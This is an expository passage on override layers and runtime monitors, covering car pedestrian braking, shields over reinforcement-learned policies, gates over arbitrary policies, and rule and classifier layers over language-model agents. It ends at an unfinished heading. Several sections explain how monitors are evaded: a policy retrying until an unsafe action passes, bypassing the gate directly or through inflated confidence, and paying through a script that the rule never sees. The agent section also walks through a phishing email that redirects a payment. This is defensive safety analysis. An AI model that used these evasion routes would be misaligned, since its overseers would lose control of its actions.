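The cars hit the dummy in 59 percent of 167 trials. The Honda did so in 84 percent of its trials, the Mazda in 88 percent and the Subaru in 2 percent. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact. With low beams, the results for the first two cars were:

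| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the dummy in reflective strips. Strips on the joints help human drivers quickly recognise the pattern of a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered separate bright segments instead of a complete human shape, but they could not establish the cause.

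More light did not always help either, as the Honda slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10. An engineer who tested only black clothing would have concluded that brighter crosswalks make both cars safer, with no reason to expect the zeros in the strips column.

The Subaru stopped in time in every trial but one, so equipment already on sale can do the task. In the other trial, with reflective strips at 10 lux, it still slowed by more than 80 percent.

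The Honda had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in the institute's earlier night-time test, in which the dummies always wore black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design for a narrow range of appearances, and recommend that testers vary the clothing.

The collision rates do not estimate how often these cars would hit real people, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions and stopped testing a combination early once a car had clearly failed or succeeded. The strips were also on black cloth, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow.

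Tests by the American motoring organisation AAA partly fill that last gap. ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* describes trials with four sedans from 2024 and 2025 and a dummy dressed in either ordinary clothes or a roadside assistance worker's high-visibility outfit. The cars avoided 60 percent of night-time collisions, compared with none in AAA's 2019 tests, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. At night, the high-visibility outfit improved avoidance in some cases, but in others the cars failed to detect the dummy at all. In daylight, they avoided the dummy in that outfit 95 percent of the time, according to The Brake Report.

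### How a good average can hide a class of missed demands

IIHS research published in 2022 found that cars with pedestrian emergency braking had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes of all severities, but that the systems made almost no difference on dark, unlit roads. The 27 percent figure is several years old, so it may understate how well the newest cars perform.

A single average can combine a large benefit in some conditions with none in others. Suppose that a quarter of all pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads, where the system has no effect. It must prevent 36 percent of the other crashes to prevent 27 percent of the total. Suppose also that half of the *fatal* crashes happen on unlit roads. If the system prevents 36 percent of the fatal crashes elsewhere, it prevents only 18 percent of all fatal crashes. These shares are invented, but nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes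 in the United States happen in the dark, counting both lit and unlit roads.

A system can fail on every case in a smaller class with little effect on its average. If people wearing reflective strips make up one in 200 demands, a system that misses all of them loses half a percentage point of coverage, which is too small a difference for any field study based on crash rates to detect.

If an automatic emergency braking system misses 10 percent of pedestrians at random, a road worker still has a 90 percent chance of protection each time a car approaches. If the misses depend on clothing, the system may fail to protect the same worker every time a car approaches at night, because the cause of the failure is the same each time.

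Mileage can be weak evidence for the same reason. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but those trips provided little evidence of how the cars would respond to a person crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk, unless enough of the trips had included such a crossing.

### The delayed US braking standard

Nearly all new light vehicles in the United States now have automatic emergency braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it on almost all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. A demanding federal performance standard for these systems is not yet in force.

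The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued that standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out its main requirements. A car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

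The rule also restricts shutoffs like the one that disabled Volvo's system in Tempe. According to BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*, nobody may deactivate the system except in very limited law-enforcement cases.

The rule set a September 2029 deadline for manufacturers to comply. Their trade association challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline to September 2031, or to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The change is still a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after publication, although NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes it as an extension.

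NHTSA says it wants the delay because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false triggers and the dangers of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. It also found it odd that the same department was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which use automatic braking too (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

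To address dormant failures, the proposal would establish procedures to verify that a braking system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver. Such a check could reveal a dead radar, but not that a working camera's software fails to recognise a person wearing reflective strips.

### Perception Simplex: a simple check on a learned detector

One proposed remedy, *Perception Simplex*, applies the Simplex idea to perception. A simple, verifiable detector runs alongside the learned one and stops the car if the learned one misses an obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this design.

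The simple detector uses lidar and ordinary geometry. It groups neighbouring laser returns into solid objects and makes no attempt to label them, so there is no label to get wrong. Its designers derived a condition under which it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x*:

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the software's settings. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be to be detected. Engineers can calculate this form of sensor coverage in advance, at least for a lidar that is working properly.

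The condition also sets a maximum safe speed. With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.2 metres for *b*, the detector is certain to find a one-metre obstacle from 80 metres and a half-metre obstacle from 30 metres. If the car checks every half second and brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop in time for the larger obstacle at up to about 26 m/s (93 km/h), but for the smaller one only at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h). The designers have to decide how small an obstacle the guarantee should cover, and the car has to stay within the maximum speed for that size.

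Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it treats everything in its field of view as a possible danger, and its only response is a full stop. Even a car parked beside the road may trigger a stop.

### When the monitor may use learned outputs

*Synergistic Simplex* tries to reduce these false triggers by letting the two detectors exchange information. In one direction, the safety layer sends the learned system the constraint that its plan violates, and the learned system proposes another plan. The safety layer checks the new plan and brakes if that plan is also unsafe. The guarantee still holds because no plan takes effect without passing the check.

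The other direction is riskier, since the monitor receives information from software that nobody has verified. Safety standards normally prohibit this. Bansal and colleagues draw a graph of which functions depend on which, and derive a rule for each kind of learned function:

- *Independent functions are allowed.* There must be no path in the graph between the function and the learned obstacle detector, in either direction. Lane detection is their example.
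- *Upstream functions are forbidden.* If the learned obstacle detector relies on a function, a fault there could make the detector miss an obstacle and mislead the monitor at the same time.
- *Downstream functions are excluded for now.* A function that uses the obstacle detector's results would create a loop, which their analysis does not cover.

With lane information, the monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores all other obstacles. If the lane information is correct and only the learned obstacle detector fails, the monitor still stops the car, as before.

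The guarantee does not cover errors in both lanes and obstacles. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error causes unsafe driving by itself, *f*₂ the chance that an unchecked missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. When both faults are present, the chances of unsafe driving are:

| Design | Chance of unsafe driving | With *f*₁ = 0.1, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
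|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.91 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | About 0.51 |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal. With these invented values, that added risk is five times the risk under Perception Simplex, so their claim depends on double faults being rare.

Simultaneous failures of the two functions may be less rare than the word "independent" suggests. The rule requires only that neither function use the other's output. Both can still use the same camera and lidar data, and in the demonstration both come from a single neural network, so glare or darkness could disturb them together, much as one careless rinse blocked two vanes on the Airbus at Perpignan.

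The main tests took place in a driving simulator, in clear daylight and without other traffic. Bansal and colleagues made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle on purpose and ran each design ten times:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
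| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops. The evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof, because ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 26 percent, even if the runs were independent. In a separate simulator, where the safety layer could send constraints to the planner, the car found a way around the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. No test combined both directions of communication.

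The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. Herzberg was crossing the road, so neither design's guarantee would have covered her. Perception Simplex might still have helped, because the lidar registered an object 5.2 seconds before impact and the design can respond to an object without classifying it first. While she was in the neighbouring lane, a monitor with lane information would have released the throttle but not braked. She was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. At its recorded speed, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², even with no lag in the brakes.

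## Shields over reinforcement-learned policies

Automatic emergency braking uses learned software to identify what is on the road, but learned software can also choose a machine's actions. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each one, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The result is a *learned policy*, a controller whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules.

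Reinforcement learning is risky outside a simulator because the learner discovers that actions such as hitting a wall are bad by taking them. It may also keep choosing dangerous actions after training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a *shield*, an override layer that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. A computer works out the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of how the world can respond to each action.

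### How a game produces the shield

The safety rule forbids some behavior and can involve timing, as in "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The model is *abstract*, meaning it leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule. It needs no probabilities, and it may include responses that never occur in practice, but it must not omit any that can occur.

The rule and the model define a game between the system and its environment. The system chooses actions, the environment chooses any response that the model permits, and the system loses if the rule is ever broken. The *winning region* contains the states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every permitted response leaves the system in that region. The recoverable region in the Simplex architecture is similar, but it depends on one particular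 backup controller.

Take a robot on a small grid with two rows of six squares. It can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. The bottom row is dry. In the top row, squares 1 to 3 are dry, squares 4 and 5 are icy, and square 6 is a hole. Commands always work on dry squares. On ice, any command may fail, and the robot then slides one square to the right. The computer solves the game by working backwards:

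1. The hole is a losing state.
2. On icy square 5, every command may slide the robot into the hole, so square 5 is losing too.
3. On icy square 4, every command may slide the robot onto square 5, so square 4 is also losing.
4. On each of the nine dry squares, the robot can stay where it is. No more squares are losing, and the dry squares form the winning region.

The shield therefore blocks "right" on square 3 of the top row and "up" on squares 4, 5 and 6 of the bottom row. It allows everything else, so the robot can still cross the grid along the bottom. A check of only the next step would let the robot move from square 3 onto the ice, because square 4 is not a hole, but by square 5 the robot would have no safe command left.

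Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre water tank as their example. Up to one litre per second flows out, and one to two litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The game has 602 states, and its solution blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres because three seconds of inflow could add six litres.

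A shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the policy's choice if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds enforce the rule and interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

The proof covers only environments that fit the model. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won, and the shield in the published construction allows every action from then on. Suppose square 3 of the top row is also icy, and the robot slides off it onto square 4 after a command to stay. The shield then stops blocking actions while the robot is in danger. The guarantee still holds, but only vacuously, like a promise about a trigger that never occurs. Engineers could instead treat the mismatch as a fault and hand control to a backup.

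### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings:

| Task | Safety rule | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| A robot visits coloured areas in two grid worlds | Do not hit a wall or a moving opponent; in one grid, do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, and generally faster learning |
| A car drives around a block | Do not hit a wall | No crashes, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
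| A submarine collects divers in the Atari game *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early and without any divers | No violations, and the same performance |
| A controller fills the water tank efficiently | Do not let the tank overflow or run dry, and keep each valve setting for three seconds | The best policy, reached much sooner |

Producing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took at most two seconds. Some of the faster learning came from extra training updates. In one version, the policy submitted a ranked list of its top three actions, and the program could learn from every action the shield rejected as well as from the one it carried out.

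The grid-world shields used exact models of their environments. In *Seaquest*, the shield took its inputs, such as the oxygen level, directly from the simulator, while the policy received only the screen image. Sensor coverage was complete by construction, so the experiments could not measure how often a shield with real sensors would miss a demand.

They do show that a policy's reward is a poor indicator of its safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in a grid with lava, where an unshielded program earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training.

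### Shields for uncertain positions

Suppose the robot on the icy grid has a poor position sensor and could be on square 2 or square 3 of the top row. "Right" is safe on square 2 but not on square 3, so the shield has to block it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to whole tasks. Their software keeps a set of the states the system could be in. After each action, it updates the set to the states that could follow and are consistent with the latest observation. The shield allows an action only if a safe plan will still exist for every set that could result. The model has to list the possible transitions but not their probabilities. For rules that only forbid certain states, the list may include extra transitions but must not omit any real ones.

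Carr and colleagues trained programs on six grid tasks for 5,000 episodes each. An episode is one attempt at the task and can include at most one violation. The average counts were:

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

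The unshielded programs broke the rule in 63 percent of their training episodes. The zeros in the second row confirm the proof but do not test the shield's model, because its list of transitions matched the simulated world.

In one task, where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, the shield barely affected the reward because the collisions it prevented were rare even without it. Training on reward alone therefore does little to teach an agent to avoid a rare danger.

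Keeping track of sets takes a lot of computation because a task with *n* states has 2^*n* − 1 possible sets, or about 137 billion for a grid task with only 37 states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide a task into parts, compute a shield for each, and allow only actions that all of these shields allow. For a 257-state maze, this cut the computing time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For a 401-state maze, the undivided computation ran out of time, while the divided one took 1,605 seconds. They warn that the agent may still break the rule if the model's transitions differ from the real ones.

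### What happens when the shield comes off

Engineers may want to remove a shield after training because it is too cautious or takes too long to compute. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, studied teams of robots that share a space. Their shield is a *safety filter*, which changes each proposed command as little as possible to prevent collisions. For 20 robots, the filter needs every robot's position and proposed command and takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, while a policy alone takes 0.6 milliseconds on each robot and needs no communication.

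Gadipudi and colleagues used a standard learning method to train a policy for three simulated robots with the filter on. When they removed the filter, the robots still reached all their goals, but they collided in 98.3 percent of episodes.

Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. First, the filter hides the consequences of bad commands. If one command would drive a robot into another robot and a second command would take it safely past, the filter may turn both into the same movement, with the same reward, so training does not favor the safe command. Second, the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contains no examples of how to escape from one.

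Their remedy has two parts. The program learns only from the commands that the robots actually carried out. It also practises on artificial near-collisions, in which it learns to copy the filter's command. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision once the filter was off:

| Training method | Three robots | Sixteen robots, without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 98.3% | 100% |
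| Learning only from executed commands | 8.0% | 100% |
| Copying the filter only | 0% | 2.0% |
| Both parts of the remedy | 0% | 7.0% |

Copying accounted for most of the improvement. In the larger team, copying alone was even safer than the full remedy, but fewer robots reached their goals (92.6 percent instead of 99.6).

Policies trained by the full method, using only local sensing, had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across several settings. By the 3/*p* rule, this supports a collision rate below about 0.17 percent for that mix of settings. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact.

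For robots that control their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a policy's errors can take the robot past the safety margin. The filter limits the robot's speed towards an obstacle to *α* times its remaining distance from the margin. If the policy never exceeds that speed by more than *ν*, the robot crosses the margin by at most *ν*/*α*. With invented values of 0.1 metres per second for *ν* and 2 per second for *α*, the limit is 5 centimetres, however long the robot runs. To derive a limit on the chance of a collision from this result, they must assume that the artificial training states cover the situations the robot will encounter.

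It is usually safer to leave the shield on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a program penalized for every blocked action may still have unsafe actions in its final policy. A shield also need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter that prevents every violation and restricts the policy as little as possible leads to the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on afterwards.

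*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter on, and explains that a policy trained this way learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. The better the policy learns this, the fewer overrides the filter logs, as with the simulated artificial pancreas.

### Why checking one proposal at a time fails

If the shield provides all the safety, engineers should be able to retrain or replace the policy without making a new safety case. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is true. They call the shield a gate, and the policy behind it can be any program that proposes actions.

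Many gates check each proposal separately with a statistical test. Suppose the test wrongly admits an unsafe action 5 percent of the time. That may be acceptable for one proposal, but many modern policies try again after a rejection. If a policy makes ten unsafe proposals in a row and the test's errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The chance that an unsafe action gets through is therefore 40 percent. After 50 proposals, it is 92 percent. In general, for an error rate *α* and *k* proposals, it is

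1 − (1 − *α*)^*k*.

The policy does not have to be hostile. It only has to keep trying until something passes.

The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. If one bad sensor reading makes the test wrong about all the proposals, the risk stays at 5 percent regardless of retries. If the errors never coincide, the risk rises to 50 percent after ten proposals and 100 percent after twenty. If engineers limit the number of tries, they can compensate by lowering the error rate. With at most 50 proposals, an error rate of 0.1 percent each keeps the total risk at or below 5 percent, however the errors are related. Any error rate above zero is too high if the tries are independent and unlimited.

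### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate certify a whole set of actions at once. The gate must then control the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. An action counts as safe here only if it also leaves the backup controller able to take over.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the set contains an unsafe action. A bad enough policy will choose that action whenever it is there, but in the other 98 percent of cases there is no unsafe action to choose. The highest risk that any policy can cause at that step is therefore exactly 2 percent. Wan and colleagues prove this even for a policy with access to the true state of the world and all the sensor noise so far.

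The result also needs a *no-bypass* condition, under which the policy must have no route to the actuators except through the gate. The gate passes a proposal only if it is in the certified set, and otherwise the backup takes over. If the policy can send commands directly on 1 percent of steps and all of those commands are unsafe, the gate cannot bring the rate of unsafe commands below 1 percent.

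A policy can also bypass the gate indirectly. If the gate skips its check whenever the policy reports high confidence, a bad policy can inhibit the check by reporting high confidence every time. The gate may still safely narrow its certified set to the actions that the policy suggests, since removing actions cannot make the set less safe.

When both conditions hold, a poor policy makes the machine less useful but does not raise the upper bound on its risk. Many of the policy's proposals fall outside the set, so the backup takes over more often.

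### The total risk

The gate rarely has exact knowledge of the state, so it works with a set of possible states, as in the shields for uncertain positions. It certifies only actions that are safe in all of them. Over a whole run, the chance of a safety violation is then at most

Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*.

- Γ is the chance that the true state falls outside the set of possible states at any time during the run.
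- *ε*ₜ is the chance that, at step *t*, the gate certifies an action that is not safe in every possible state. The symbol Σ means that these chances are added up over all the steps.
- *η* is the chance that the safety case made at design time, including the one for the backup, turns out to be wrong.

No violation can occur if the true state is always in the set, the gate certifies only safe actions, and the design-time case holds. Every violation therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail, so the probability of a violation is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of failing.

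With invented values of 0.001 for Γ, 0.0005 for *η* and one in a million for each *ε*ₜ, a run of 10,000 steps has a risk of at most 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.0005, or 1.15 percent. Most of this limit comes from tiny errors in the gate's calculation, which add up over the steps. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend an exact calculation without random sampling, which makes every *ε*ₜ zero and lowers the limit in this example to 0.15 percent.

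The formula depends on the sensors, through Γ, but not on the policy. Γ is easy to underestimate. If a gate estimates 13 independent quantities and each range has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, the chance that all 13 do is only 51 percent. Γ must also hold for every policy, but ranges calibrated on one policy's runs may fail when a new policy takes the machine into different situations.

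Γ should also include faults that several sensors share. A range built around the readings of the two frozen vanes on the Airbus near Perpignan would have looked precise but excluded the true value.

### A limit that no gate can beat

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any gate can do when its sensors cannot clearly tell two states apart. Suppose a car is on a dark road. In one state the road is clear, and in the other a person is standing ahead. Driving on is safe only in the first. Three numbers describe the gate's position:

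- The wrong-admission risk, *α*, is the chance that the gate certifies an unsafe action when the person is there.
- The wrong-rejection rate, *β*, is the chance that it refuses to let the car drive on when the road is clear.
- The distinguishability, *δ*, is the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any set of sensor readings. It is 0 if the readings follow the same pattern in both states, and 1 if they never overlap.

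The theorem is that

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

The proof compares how often the gate lets the car drive on in each state:

1. When the person is there, letting the car drive on is an error, so it happens with a probability of at most *α*.
2. The gate's decision depends only on the sensor readings and perhaps some random numbers of its own. Changing from one state to the other can therefore change the probability of any decision by at most *δ*.
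3. So when the road is clear, the gate lets the car drive on with a probability of at most *α* + *δ*. By definition, that probability is 1 − *β*. Rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose the designers accept a wrong-admission risk of 0.01 and the sensors have a distinguishability of 0.2. The gate must then stop the car at least 79 percent of the time when the road is clear. To keep wrong rejections to at most 5 percent at the same wrong-admission risk, the designers need sensors with a distinguishability of at least 0.94.

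The limit applies equally to a neural network and to a gate with a machine-checked proof. It quantifies the trade-off between missed and false triggers that every override layer faces, and only better information can improve that trade-off.

Taking more readings may help, but slowly. If a sensor has Gaussian noise and the difference between the states shifts its average reading by *s* standard deviations, the distinguishability after *T* readings is at most *s*√*T*/2. When *s* is 0.1, reaching a distinguishability of 0.94 takes at least 354 readings, or almost 18 seconds at 20 readings per second. When *s* is zero, no number of readings is enough. This was the case for the frozen vanes, which gave the same values whether or not the aircraft was about to stall.

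### Ways around the limit

The theorem does not mean that a machine with poor sensors has to be unsafe. Designers of the car have several options:

- *Exclude the dangerous state by design.* A fence can keep people off the road. The safety case then depends on the fence, so somebody has to inspect it.
- *Allow only actions that are safe in both states.* The car can drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects a person. It never has to settle whether somebody is further ahead.
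- *Hand over to the backup.* The car can stop. This works only if the backup is safe in both states, which is harder to arrange for an aircraft.
- *Add sensors.* A thermal camera can raise the distinguishability because a warm body changes its readings even in the dark. A second ordinary camera may add little, since darkness affects both.

The first three options make the ambiguity harmless without removing it, usually with some loss of speed or freedom of movement. Designers can also accept a higher wrong-admission risk and use the theorem to determine how large it is.

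### Monitors learned from data

All these guarantees need a model of the system, and engineers often lack a good one. One alternative is to train a classifier that predicts danger directly from sensor readings. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) argue that such classifiers need a lot of data and are often inaccurate. They instead learn a model from data, which the monitor uses to calculate the risk.

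In one of their examples, an autonomous aircraft uses cameras to watch for vehicles near the runway. The monitor estimates the chance that a vehicle will come too close within a certain number of steps, and raises an alarm if the chance exceeds a threshold. The model is an *interval hidden Markov model*, which describes how the true situation changes from step to step and which observations each situation produces. It gives each probability of change as a range instead of a single number.

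The monitor uses whichever values in the ranges make the danger greatest. Suppose a waiting vehicle drove onto the runway in 10 of 100 simulated landings, and the learned range for the probability of this is 5 to 18 percent. If the alarm threshold is 15 percent, a monitor that used the top of the range would raise the alarm, while one that used the simple estimate of 10 percent would not. More simulated runs narrow the range, which reduces false triggers.

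Skurka and colleagues call a monitor "cautious" if its risk estimate is never lower than an ideal monitor's. They prove that their monitor is cautious if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. Designers have to supply the list of possible situations and changes, for example from the laws of physics. If no vehicle in the simulator ever reverses onto the runway, the learned ranges may be wrong about real vehicles that do.

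Even an ideal monitor can be wrong, because it has only the observations. If glare completely hides a vehicle from the cameras, both the ideal estimate of risk and a cautious one may be low. In tests with the same amount of data, the learned models were safer and more accurate than classifiers trained directly on the observations.

Engineers can also measure a monitor's errors and include them when calculating the total risk. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, describes work by Kaczmarek that does this with a monitor's miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay. For example, a monitor that misses 1 percent of demands at random has an 18 percent chance of missing at least one of 20 demands.

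Such a figure applies only to demands like those measured, as the IIHS tests with reflective strips showed. A retrained policy may create different demands, so engineers should measure the rates again. Deliberately corrupted sensor inputs are a separate problem because the errors an attacker causes have no fixed rate.

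## Override layers over language-model agents

A shield over a learned policy needs a model that lists every way the world can respond to an action. Nobody has such a model for a program that can write code, send emails and pay bills. A *language-model agent* is a large language model connected to software tools. The language model acts by writing a *tool call*, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. An ordinary program called the *harness* carries out the call and returns the result as text, and the language model then writes its next call.

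The harness is a natural place for an override layer because each tool call passes through it before running. Some layers apply fixed rules to the calls. Others use a *classifier*, a program trained on examples, to estimate from the text whether something harmful is happening.

### A payment checked by a rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger event, a set of conditions and an enforcement step. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son, and a rule requires confirmation for transfers to anyone outside the family:

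1. The model writes a call to the Transfer tool, with Bob as the recipient.
2. AgentSpec intercepts the call before the harness carries it out. The tool's name matches the rule's trigger event.
3. A short function checks whether the recipient is a family member.
4. If so, the payment goes ahead. If not, the agent pauses and the user decides.

Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a preset action or tell the language model to re-examine its plan. Re-examination is a weak backup controller because it relies on the same unverified model that the layer is meant to check.

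Wang and colleagues point out that the user may know another Bob, such as a new employee. If the function in step 3 compares only first names, a payment to the employee counts as a payment to the son, and the rule does nothing. Comparing account numbers would fix that, but the no-bypass condition for shields applies here too. If the agent could also pay by running a script that contacts the bank, a payment made that way would never produce the Transfer event that triggers the rule.

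### The same payment checked by a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-known layer of the second kind, which Anthropic built for its Claude models. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that the developers use to generate training examples. They check conversations, but a classifier trained to detect fraud could check the payment in the same way.

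Suppose the agent has read an email, apparently from Bob, that gives a new account number and pleads for payment within the hour. The classifier computes a score from the text of the user's request, the email and the proposed call, and the layer blocks the call if the score exceeds a threshold. The urgent tone and the change of account may raise the score, whereas the family rule has no condition for either. But a calm, well-written email might leave the score low, and nothing in the text shows who owns the account.

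Anthropic's first system used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares it with three later designs. One uses a single classifier for the whole exchange, which helps when an answer is harmful only in combination with the question. The other two work in stages, so that a classifier requiring more compute runs only on the exchanges flagged by one requiring less. In the production version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the language model as it processes the text.

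As a hypothetical example, suppose the first stage adds 1 percent to the computation needed to run the model and passes on 5 percent of exchanges, and the second stage would add 25 percent if it examined every exchange. Together they add an average of 1 + 0.05 × 25, or 2.25 percent, instead of 25 percent. If the first stage passes on 98 percent of harmful exchanges, the second cannot catch the other 2 percent because it never examines them. If the second stage flags 97 percent of the harmful exchanges it receives, the two stages catch about 95 percent of all harmful exchanges.

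### How well the rules worked

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first, which wrote and ran code, received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and tried to run 422 programs. The researchers' hand-written rules flagged 333 of those programs.

They report that the rules caught over 90 percent of the risky code. The counts support this if we exclude two categories, totaling 58 programs, in which the rules flagged nothing. Inspection showed that the agent had not written the requested flaws in those programs. The rules flagged 333 of the remaining 364 programs, or 91 percent. But of the 31 they passed, 22 were in one category, "side channel vulnerability", where the rules flagged only 3 of 25. As in the tests of pedestrian braking, the average hid a class of demands that the layer nearly always missed.

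Wang and colleagues examined the flagged programs and let about one in six through as harmless. The test contained only risky instructions, so it does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. It carried out as many as 79 percent of the dangerous instructions in a category without rules, and none with them. One rule, which allows pouring only onto things that may get wet, prevented 96 dangerous scenarios by itself. This test did include safe tasks, and the share that the robot completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent with the rules. The third agent, a self-driving system, obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios with the rules.

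These results show that the rule language can express the necessary checks. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar dangers, because people wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks. In a second experiment, OpenAI's o1, a model far behind today's best, wrote the rules. For the first two agents, it received a tenth of the cases as examples, and Wang and colleagues tested its rules on the rest:

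| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Flagged 91% of programs, leaving out two categories | Caught 87% of risky cases |
| Household robot | Stopped every dangerous instruction | Caught 71% of dangerous tasks |
| Self-driving system | Complied in 8 of 8 scenarios | Complied in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The 71 percent figure is the reported recall, the share of dangerous tasks that the rules caught. The paper also gives 95.56 percent, first as the rules' precision (the share of stopped tasks that were dangerous) and then as the share of risky cases stopped, which contradicts the 71 percent recall.

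Some of o1's rules were too narrow and others too broad. One covered the sensitive files named in its examples but missed similar ones. Another did not cover a kettle full of wine, which should not go on the stove. A third banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not have watered a plant.

The checks take almost no time. Evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the code agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds. Waiting for a person to answer takes far longer. Rules can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short checks on tool arguments and database records, with tools that would carry out forbidden calls. The checks could raise the task completion rate by blocking changes to the records that would have made a task impossible to finish correctly.

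### How well the classifiers worked

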